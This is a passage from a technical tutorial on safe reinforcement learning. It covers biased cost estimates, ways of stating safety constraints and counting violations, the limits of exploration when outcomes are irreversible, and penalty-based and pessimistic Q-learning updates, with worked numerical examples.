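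The missing data may not have been the whole cause. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the disasters more often, which should have helped if the loss of those transitions fully explained the failures, but this did no better than the ordinary network. This is probably because a fatal transition lowers the value of only the last action, when it is often too late to recover, while the fear model also marks the states leading up to it as dangerous. The Atari results were mixed. On Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

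Later work has kept the separate store of bad experiences. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared real mice with a learner called TD-MPC2 in an arena where a robot predator punished them with puffs of air. The mice avoided the predator after one puff, while the learner usually needed several. The learner improved faster when surprising transitions were replayed more often, but its behaviour hardly changed. In short runs, it performed best when half the transitions in each batch were negative, and multiplying the negative rewards by 200 made it take more cautious routes along the walls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps a simulated four-legged robot's safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and mixes them in a fixed ratio. It does this for the same reason as Lipton and colleagues, which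 is that failures become scarce as the policy improves.

Forgetting remains an open problem when the environment changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found high levels of forgetting in current safe learning methods. Replaying old experience reduced forgetting relative to those methods, but raised the total safety cost and gave the lowest final reward in one comparison. Those experiments used PPO, an on-policy method, so replay may work better in an off-policy learner designed around it.

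### The same error in cost estimates

A designer can record harm as a separate cost, so that the learner maximises reward while keeping total cost under a limit. The dangerous error is then underestimation rather than overestimation. When a learner picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, it favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. If ten actions each truly cost 1 and their estimates have a standard error of 1, the smallest estimate averages 1 − 1.54 = −0.54, although a negative cost may be impossible. The bootstrap target c + γ · min_b Q_C(s′, b), where c is the cost just incurred and Q_C the estimated future cost, then passes the underestimate back to earlier states.

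This can happen even if the learner does not explicitly minimise cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and ten high-reward actions each lead to a true total cost of 30, with a standard error of 5 in the estimates. Each action has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so the chance that at least one does is again 82%. A learner that chooses the highest-reward action that appears to meet the limit will probably exceed it.

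*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, neither the ranking of actions nor the policy changes. If every cost estimate is 5 too low, a policy with a true cost of 28 appears to cost 23 and to meet a limit of 25. Many algorithms also raise the weight on cost when the estimate exceeds the limit and lower it when the estimate is below, so they would lower the weight while the policy was exceeding the limit.

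Two groups have measured the error directly by running the current policy and comparing its actual discounted costs with the estimates:

| Measurement | Learners tested | Test episodes per comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | SAC with an adjustable weight on cost (off-policy) | 100 | Severe underestimation and frequent breaches of the limit |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | CPO and PID Lagrangian (on-policy) | 1,000 | Consistent, significant underestimation in several environments |

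The second result is surprising if off-policy learning is the only cause, because CPO, which limits how far the policy can move in each update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost by feedback, both learn from fresh data. Wu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse off-policy because the replayed data comes from older policies. This seems plausible, but the two studies used different tasks, so we cannot tell from them how much worse it is. A delay in learning could also explain part of the gap, since cost estimates lag behind a policy that is becoming more dangerous. But delay alone should produce overestimates when the policy is becoming safer, so it is a poor explanation for costs being consistently underestimated.

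More recent off-policy literature treats the bias as established. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) write that off-policy learners break their limits partly because of this bias and partly because their exploration ignores cost. Their algorithm, COX-Q, addresses both problems. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) reports the same concern about the bias when learning from fixed data.

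Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both saw fewer violations when they raised the cost estimates, which is evidence that the bias causes violations. Gao and colleagues' correction depends on how closely a state resembles past unsafe ones. When they added a constant instead, violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. Where the errors occur therefore seems to matter as well as their average size, and a designer cannot count on a uniform safety margin to correct them.

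### Comparing predictions with outcomes

If greedy steps keep causing violations, the designer can tell a badly chosen reward from wrong Q-values by freezing the estimates, running the policy and comparing each prediction with the actual outcome. Suppose the delivery robot's chosen action has a Q-value of 6.2 and γ is 0.9. If the next three rewards are −1, −1 and 10 and the episode ends, the realised return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, which matches the prediction. If the third reward is instead −50 for a fall, the realised return is −42.4. A single bad result may be chance, so the designer needs to average over many episodes. A predicted return well above the realised average, or a predicted cost well below it, suggests estimation errors. If the predictions are accurate and the violations continue, the designer should look at the reward or the cost limit.

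A comparison of predicted and realised returns has to use the actions the learner chose. In the example of ten risky actions, the average error is zero over all ten but 1.54 for the highest-rated one. The comparison must also test the policy whose value the estimates describe, which means turning exploration off for Q-learning and leaving it on for Sarsa. In SAC, the predicted return includes the bonus for randomness, so the realised return must include it too.

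*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows this procedure on Atari games. Atari learners usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so the realised returns must be computed from clipped rewards too. This makes the comparison fair but can hide a safety problem. On the cliff grid, clipping would turn the −100 for a fall into −1, the same as an ordinary step. The predictions could then be perfectly accurate even though the learner has no reason to avoid falling apart from the lost time. The designer should therefore also record the unclipped rewards and the violations.

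When a time limit cuts an episode short, *Deep Double Q-learning* fills in the missing future return with the network's own Q-value for the last state. If a cost estimate is checked this way, any error in the network's Q-values can affect both the estimate and the total it is compared with. Longer test episodes reduce this effect because discounting shrinks the network's contribution to the total.

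Testing for rare disasters takes many episodes. If a policy has a 1% chance of disaster per episode, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no disasters. The cost estimate would then look too high, when it may be correct or too low. In 1,000 episodes, the expected number of disasters is ten. Results also need to be grouped by distance to the hazard, because thousands of accurate predictions in open space can hide a large error near the edge. Like the reruns with Expected Sarsa, these tests should be run in a simulator where possible. They also need to be repeated during training, because each change in the policy can lead to states where nobody has checked the estimates.

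## Stating the safety requirement and counting violations

Accurate cost estimates are useful only if the cost measures the harm that matters. Before training starts, the designer must decide what counts as a violation, how many violations are acceptable and over what period. These choices can change whether the same behavior counts as safe. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs in one of every hundred delivery rounds meets an average limit of 0.05 falls per round but fails a requirement of no falls at all.

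### Four forms of requirement

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. They differ mainly in whether they limit an average or a probability. The table gives the basic forms and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. F is the set of forbidden states, s_t the state at step t, c_t the cost at that step and T the last step. The designer chooses the limits d and δ.

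| Form | Formula | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | P(s_t ∈ F for some t) = 0 | The robot never enters the stairs | No violations |
| Limit on expected cost | E[c_0 + … + c_T] ≤ d | The robot spends at most 25 steps per episode in a crowded area, on average | Any cost in a single episode, if the average stays within d |
| Bound on probability | P(s_t ∈ F for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ | At most 1% of delivery rounds include a fall | Violations of any number and severity in a fraction δ of episodes |
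| Temporal-logic rule | G(opened → open ∧ X open ∧ X X open) | A valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds | Every sequence of events that keeps the rule |

A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with a reward to maximise and a limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues count it among the most popular forms of safety constraint, partly because cost adds up over time just as reward does, so a learner can estimate both in the same way. But a policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still have disastrous episodes. Suppose each step in a forbidden state costs 1, episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25. A policy that costs nothing in 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in forbidden states averages exactly 25, which meets the limit. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this flaw "expectation myopia" in *SteinGate*.

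The designer can instead require every episode to stay within the limit. Wachi and colleagues show that this becomes a step-by-step constraint if the state includes the remaining budget. For a motor that may overheat for 25 seconds per shift and has already done so for 10, the state would include the remaining 15 seconds. This stricter rule can lower the reward. In a small example in *ProSh* (2025), the expected-cost limit is 0.5, and the best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of the paths it can follow has a cost above 0.5, so a method that enforces the limit in every episode cannot find this policy.

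An expected-cost limit can also bound the probability of a violation. If each forbidden step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violations. Setting d = 0.01 therefore keeps that probability at or below 1%, while d = 25 gives no useful bound because probabilities never exceed 1. The limit can also reject policies that meet the probability bound. For example, a policy that enters a forbidden state in 0.5% of episodes and stays there for ten steps has an expected cost of 0.05, which exceeds the limit of 0.01.

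Discounting weakens this guarantee because a violation late in the episode hardly counts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for this by, in effect, lowering the limit from δ to δ · γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, the limit becomes 0.37% for an episode of 100 steps and about 0.00004% for one of 1,000 steps. For a probability bound over long episodes, it is better to leave the cost undiscounted.

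In the valve rule, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses such rules because a list of forbidden states cannot express them directly. Whether closing the valve is a violation depends on how long it has been open. If the state includes that time, a list of forbidden states can express the rule. The method covers only rules whose violation becomes certain at a definite moment. This excludes "the robot eventually delivers the parcel", since a late parcel may still arrive.

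### How small risks add up

A small risk per step can add up to a large risk over an episode. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.5% on every step, provided none has happened so far. The learner completes 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one violation is about 39%. Over 1,000 steps it exceeds 99%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this product of per-step probabilities as the learner's objective. The steps need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

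Logs usually contain the percentage of steps with a violation, which is harder to convert into a percentage of episodes. If 0.5% of steps have a violation and episodes last 100 steps, the average is half a violation per episode. As many as 50% of episodes may contain one violation each, or as few as 0.5% may have a violation at every step.

The designer should therefore start from the acceptable risk for the whole period and work backwards. A 1% risk over 100 steps allows about 0.01% per step, and a 1% risk over a million training steps allows about one in 100 million per step. The earlier epsilon-greedy learner, with ε = 0.1 and one harmful action out of four, has a 92% chance of taking that action at least once in 100 steps. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an ε of about 0.0004, which leaves almost no exploration.

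### Why a learner that knows nothing cannot be safe

Even a tiny ε does not help a learner that has no idea which action is harmful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the learner's two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. A learner that picks the first action with probability p ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p if that action is the good one, and with probability p if it is the bad one. Whatever the algorithm, it therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of these two cases. Adding the option to do nothing would help only if the learner knew beforehand that doing nothing was safe.

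Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the learner can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy, so every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They call a learner safe if, when recalled at a random moment, it can return home with at least a chosen probability, the safety level.

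A list of safe states and actions cannot replace this definition. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the same first action begins both a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and a policy that is certain to end in a trap, so the action by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is quick to check. It rules out some safe policies, but it never admits an unsafe one if the learner's initial beliefs about its surroundings are sound.

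In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but could not climb back up. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. Caution therefore improved exploration here, but too much slowed the rover down. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible. Whenever the algorithm replans, it treats the rover's current position as its new home, so the safety level applies to each plan separately and the risk can add up over the mission.

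Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result. They call a learner strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A learner stuck in a trap still meets this definition once it does as well as possible inside the trap. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they call incapacitation.

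The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the learner tries some sequence of actions n times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Another computable environment would have looked identical so far, but would give maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The learner would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep trying every sequence.
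2. If each attempt destroys the learner with probability at least q, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − q)^n, which falls to zero as n grows.

The theorem does not cover Q-learning directly, because epsilon-greedy exploration is too simple to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. But the convergence proof by Watkins and Dayan also requires that every action be tried infinitely often, so the second step applies to it unchanged. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing, so the word "incapacitated" can make the result sound worse than it is. A designer can make the event inaccessible from the start, without an accident, by removing the harmful action before training.

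Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues group the responses to this problem into three kinds. The designer can assume that every error is recoverable, give the learner prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. Cohen and colleagues took the third approach with a learner called Mentee, which gives up asymptotic optimality and lets a mentor choose the action with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. They proved that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a permanent trap with probability 0.2, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It outscored three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outscored its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe,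 and it can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in general, a learner with a mentor who can help must keep asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The 2025 paper extends this result to learners that must also earn reward, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. The bound on the total shortfall from the mentor's reward grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about 4 million (2^22) times as many steps. Actual performance may be much better than the bound.

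### What the designer may know beforehand

Since safety during training depends on outside knowledge, the designer should take stock of it before choosing a method.

| Known in advance | Methods it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A full model, with the probability of each next state | Planning a safe policy before training; a shield that limits the probability of a violation | The model may be wrong |
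| Only which transitions are possible | A shield that blocks any action after which a violation could become unavoidable | It may block nearly everything |
| A safe controller or a set of safe states | Handing over control in time; exploring outward from safe states | Better states may lie out of reach |
| Records of past operation | Learning from fixed data; a safety critic, if the records include violations | Purely safe records do not show where danger begins |
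| A simulator in which violations are harmless | Penalties, cost constraints and safety critics, which can all learn from violations | The real system may behave differently |

For the second row, Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse description of the environment, as long as it includes everything that could happen in the real one. If a car is approaching a cliff, the description must include the braking distance, because the car has to start braking well before the edge.

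A learner can explore as long as a safe controller takes over in time. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to the controller when uncertainty about the consequences grows too large. The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), starts from a few points known to be safe and visits a new one only when nearby measurements indicate that it is safe and that the learner can get back. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also enlarges its safe set as data rules out possible behaviours of the system. These methods fail if safety changes abruptly between neighbouring states, as at a cliff edge that the model treats as smooth ground.

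Learning from records adds no violations, because the learner takes no actions, but the finished policy may still be unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) tests the difficult case where the records contain only safe behaviour. The experiments keep only 100 unsafe samples per task, to check cost functions written by a language model. The designer's general knowledge of what is dangerous therefore has to make up for most of the missing unsafe examples.

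A simulator permits the widest choice of methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025) assumes one explicitly and requires only the finished policy to be safe.

### What to count

Measuring violations matters because many popular methods do not guarantee safety. In the comparison by Wachi and colleagues, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods for constrained Markov decision processes, have no theoretical safety guarantee during or after training. Most methods that do guarantee safety during training use constraints that apply at each step.

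The designer should report violations during training separately from those of the finished policy. Li and colleagues apply the same cost limit to both, and point out that off-policy methods do not automatically meet it in training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires every policy executed in training to meet the limit, but estimates each policy's cost from separate evaluation runs. These estimates help assess expected cost, but they do not replace a count of the violations that occurred in training.

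For each phase, the log should include the total number of violations, the rates per step and per episode, the percentage of episodes with at least one violation, and the highest episode cost. A single rate can mislead when a violation ends the episode. A robot that always crashes after 50 steps and one that always crashes after 1,000 both have one violation per episode, but their rates per step are 2% and 0.1%.

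Chemingui and colleagues report the percentage of episodes that stayed within a cost limit of 25 during the last 2 million of 10 million training steps. On PointGoal1, where a simulated robot steers to a target past hazards, CPO stayed within the limit in only 26% of episodes, while their own method, SteinGate, did so in 99%. The average reward in the episodes within the limit was 19.2 for CPO and 9.8 for SteinGate, but this comparison favors CPO because it leaves out the 74% of its episodes that broke the limit. The measure also excludes the first 8 million steps, when the policy has had the least training.

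Results need to cover several training runs, because the same algorithm can produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in the next. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports five runs of one method on a simulated driving task. Their mean cost was 22.06, but only three stayed within the budget. Even five safe runs out of five would be weak evidence, because a method that produces an unsafe policy in 30% of runs would still produce five safe ones in a row 17% of the time.

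### Benchmarks and their limits

Many of these comparisons use *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated robot tasks that includes 40 navigation and 6 speed-limit tasks for a single robot. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), each step over the speed limit adds a cost of 1, as does touching a wall in the circle tasks. In the goal tasks, the cost grows with how far the robot enters a hazard. An unconstrained PPO learner exceeded the cost limit by a factor of 1.8 on a task with an ant-like robot and 7.6 on one with a dog-like robot.

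The benchmark's usual limit is 25 per episode, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but researchers often choose their own:

| Source | Tasks | Limit on average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chemingui and colleagues | Navigation | 25, with further tests at 10 and 40 |
| Li and colleagues | Speed limits; navigation | 5; 10 |
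| *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* | Navigation and speed limits | 10 |
| *SB-TRPO* | Tasks where any violation is unacceptable | 0 |

A policy with an average cost of 8 on a navigation task would therefore count as safe in three of these studies and unsafe in the fourth. A limit of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, which may be reasonable for briefly driving too fast but makes no sense for falls down a staircase. *SB-TRPO* makes this objection and sets the limit to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero, so the requirement becomes a ban on unsafe states. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has an adjustable limit and adds costs for rising too high or touching the ground with the wrong limb.

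Tests on fixed data often use the DSRL benchmark. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) applies its standard protocol, under which a policy is safe if its average cost is at most 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and at most 5 on two other sets of tasks. The study trains each method three times and tests each resulting policy for 20 episodes.

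### When the count is zero

Suppose a policy completes n independent episodes without a violation. If its true rate is p per episode, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes 1,000 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 0.3% per episode. A policy with that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one violation in the next 1,000 episodes. If one violation occurs in the 1,000 episodes, the limit rises to about 0.47%. The DSRL study tests each policy for 20 episodes, so the limit for a policy with no violations is about 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

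The calculation requires independent episodes with the same policy, under the conditions in which the system will work. Training episodes do not qualify because the policy changes between them, and 1,000 consecutive steps of one episode do not qualify because they are not independent. Pooling the 60 test episodes from three training runs would give a limit of about 5%, but this limit would apply to the average of those three policies, not to the one the designer intends to deploy. If the designer retrains until a policy passes, that policy needs a fresh test, because it may have passed the last one by luck. If each unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

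## Penalising danger and making the update more cautious

The simplest way to make a Q-learner respect a safety requirement is to subtract a penalty from its reward at every violation. The algorithm stays the same, with one set of Q-values. A second group of methods leaves the reward alone and lowers the bootstrap target wherever something might go wrong. Either change takes only a few lines of code. The hard part is usually choosing how much caution to add, because the right amount depends on how dangerous the task is.

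### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short one gives a reward of 10 but has a 10% chance of disaster, and the safe one gives 6. With a penalty P for the disaster, the short route has an average return of 10 − 0.1 × P, so the robot prefers the safe route only if P exceeds 40. Even a penalty of 30, three times the short route's reward, leaves that route with an average return of 7.

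Delay raises the figure. If the reward arrives at once and the disaster follows 20 steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about 12% of its size, and P must exceed 40 / 0.9^20, or about 329. In general,

P > (difference in reward) / (p · γ^k)

where p is the probability of the disaster and k the delay in steps. Without discounting, the delay would not matter. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study risk-averse learning for undiscounted tasks.

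Under the formula, the required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer later raises the reward for the short route from 10 to 20, the penalty must exceed 140 instead of 40. According to *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), designers increasingly record safety costs separately from the reward because this avoids having to find the right balance between them.

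Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar condition for tasks without randomness. Their analysis covers irrecoverable states, from which a violation follows whatever the learner does, such as driving too fast to stop before a pedestrian. Suppose the violation comes within H steps, and the learner then receives −C at every step forever. Safe actions have higher Q-values than unsafe ones if

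C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. The designer needs no probability here, but does need an upper limit on H. For a car, this is the time it takes to stop.

With random outcomes, the penalty depends on how much the learner's choices affect the risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. They propose that the reward for the unsafe state should be below

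min( R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / K )

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. K measures controllability, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. For the two routes, with one step each, R_min = 6, R_max = 10, D = 1 and K = 0.1, which gives −40 again.

D and K are hard to measure because their definitions cover every possible policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore set K to 1 and let the learner estimate the rest from the lowest and highest values so far, starting from 0. The penalty then grows during training. They expect it to keep growing in random tasks, as accidents lower the learned values, but this doesn't always happen. On the two routes, no value rises above 10 or falls below 0, so the penalty would stop at 10. The short route would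 still be worth at least 8, and the robot would keep choosing it.

### Penalties that are too small, too large or too late

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested Q-learning on a small grid containing lava, varying the penalty for the lava between 0 and 5. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its choice a quarter of the time. Averaged over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each, small penalties produced policies that failed more often, while large ones slowed learning. In a 2026 study of adaptive shielding, learners with a penalty but no shield were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes in one environment and 99.2% in another, so a penalty is little evidence that a learner is safe.

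A very large penalty can make the learner avoid a route that is worth taking. Suppose the short route's true risk is 0.1% and the penalty is 1,000. The route is worth 10 − 1 = 9 on average, more than the safe one. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a single disaster lowers its Q-value from 10 to −90. Each later success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10, so the learner needs 31 successes before the short route's Q-value is higher than the safe route's again. With ε = 0.1, it tries the short route at random on only 5% of visits, so 31 successes take about 620 visits. If the short route is the only way to the goal, the learner may stop trying to reach the goal.

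A penalty has no effect until the learner receives it. A robot that starts out preferring the short route has its first disaster on its tenth trip, on average, whether the penalty is 50 or 5,000. Thomas and colleagues object to model-free learners because they have to enter some unsafe states to learn to avoid them, even though the engineer often knows which states those are. Their method trains a model of the environment and applies the penalty in simulated runs of ten steps. On four simulated robots, it earned rewards comparable to those of several model-free safe learners, with far fewer violations. It doesn't entirely prevent early accidents, because the model's initial data comes from a random policy acting in the real environment.

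### Allowing for a wrong action at the next step

One way to make the target more cautious is to allow for actions other than the best-looking one. Expected Sarsa, which served earlier as a diagnostic test, can also be used as a remedy:

target = r + γ · Σ_b π(b | s′) · Q(s′, b)

Here π(b | s′) is the probability that the learner takes action b in state s′. For the landing beside the stairs, where the Q-values were 8, 5 and −50, this update lowers the target from 6.2 to about 4.4 at ε = 0.1. Because ε is known, the designer does not have to guess how much caution to add. As with Sarsa, though, the margin disappears as ε shrinks, and it covers only exploration mistakes.

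Chris Gaskett proposed a more pessimistic target in 2003, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe alongside other early methods. It mixes the best and the worst next action:

target = r + γ · [ (1 − β) · max_b Q(s′, b) + β · min_b Q(s′, b) ]

With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 1 the target always uses the value of the worst action. On the landing, β = 0.1 gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−50)) = 0.98. This is much lower than the Expected Sarsa target because the swerve gets the full 10% weight, while under epsilon-greedy exploration it gets only a third of that weight.

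The caution also builds up along a route. In a corridor of ten states, each with one disastrous action, a learner with β = 0.1 values the route as if the disaster had a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With β = 0.5 the figure is 99.9%. This probably explains why Gaskett found that, on a cliff grid with random slips, a learner with β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as one that always assumed the worst, although the β = 0.5 learner did sometimes reach the goal.

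Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, give β a concrete meaning as the probability that something other than the learner controls the next action. Their general formula replaces the maximum with

V(s′) = Σ_i p_i · Σ_b σ_i(b | s′) · Q(s′, b)

where controller i takes over with probability p_i and chooses action b with probability σ_i(b | s′). If the controllers are the greedy policy and an attacker that always picks the worst action, the result is Gaskett's formula. If the second controller picks actions at random with probability ε, it is the Expected Sarsa target for epsilon-greedy exploration. The learner can prepare for an attack or a fault without experiencing one, but it still needs an estimate of how bad each action would be.

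Klima and colleagues proved that the Q-values converge for any fixed probability of attack, and that they converge to the ordinary optimal values if that probability shrinks to zero. They compared their methods with Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa on cliff walking and on a "puddle world", where two agents jointly steer one robot and a step into a puddle loses 100 points. In one set of tests, with the attack probability and ε both set to 0.1 during training, the new methods earned clearly higher rewards than the others over the first 100 episodes. After 100,000 episodes they still beat Q-learning and Sarsa, but Expected Sarsa did about as well in some settings.

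A second set of tests trained each method without attacks and then attacked the finished policy, with probabilities from 0.1% to 20% per state. In the puddle world, the robust version of Q-learning did best over the whole range. Even when set up for very rare attacks, it learned a path as long as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. On the cliff, which offers few routes, it sometimes did no better than Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. Setting the attack probability in the target to 0.1 also worked well in most tests where the true probability was different. This is encouraging for a designer who has only a rough idea of the risk, but the tests compared rewards, not numbers of violations.

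Sarsa was unstable in these tests and learned different paths at different learning rates, whereas Expected Sarsa gave the same result at every rate. Expected Sarsa is therefore the better choice when the only aim is to account for exploration.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

An action can also be dangerous because the environment is random, as on the short route. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a counterpart of Q-learning that looks for the policy with the best worst case. In terms of rewards, its update is

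Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) )

Under Heger's rule, each Q-value can only fall, so after one disaster on the short route, the route's value drops to 10 − P and stays there, however many successful trips follow. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's in which one policy earns 1 point more on average than another, but its worst outcome is 266 points lower. Q-learning selects the first policy, while Heger's rule selects the second.

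Mihatsch and Neuneier chose a less extreme rule in 2002. They start from the surprise in each update, δ = r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), and give bad surprises more weight than good ones:

- if δ > 0: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 − κ) · δ
- if δ ≤ 0: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 + κ) · δ

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1, and positive values make the learner cautious. On the short route with κ = 0.5, each disaster pulls the estimate down with weight 1.5 and each success pulls it up with weight 0.5. The two balance when 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − Q) = 0.1 × 1.5 × (Q − 10 + P), which gives Q = 10 − 0.25 × P. The 10% risk therefore counts as 25%, and a penalty above 16 is enough. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extends the approach by applying other utility functions to the surprise, and proves that the resulting Q-learning converges.

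Much recent work instead uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total. If that share is 20%, half of these worst outcomes on the short route are disasters, so the route is worth 10 − 0.5 × P. The table shows how large the penalty must be under each rule for the robot to prefer the safe route.

| Rule | Penalty must exceed, at 10% risk | Penalty must exceed, at 0.1% risk |
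|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 40 | 4,000 |
| Uneven weighting, κ = 0.5 | 16 | about 1,340 |
| CVaR of the worst 20% | 8 | 800 |
| Heger's worst case | 4 | 4 |

Only Heger's rule doesn't require the designer to know the probability, because it treats a disaster that happens once in a million trips like one that happens every day. If every route has some tiny risk of the same disaster, the rule rates them all equally. Gaskett found it so pessimistic on his cliff grid that it did more harm than good. A single faulty sensor reading would also lower an entry permanently. Because entries cannot rise, they have to start at or above their correct values, which encourages a greedy learner to try everything, including harmful actions. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) limits the pessimism by considering only the worst of a finite list of models of the environment.

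Heger's rule does not protect against the learner's own exploration, because it still uses the maximum over next actions. On the landing, where each action has a predictable result, it would value entering at 6.2, as Q-learning does. A designer therefore needs to know whether the danger comes from random actions or random outcomes before choosing a target. When both matter, the surrogate method of Shani and colleagues can help, because it treats exploration as part of the environment.

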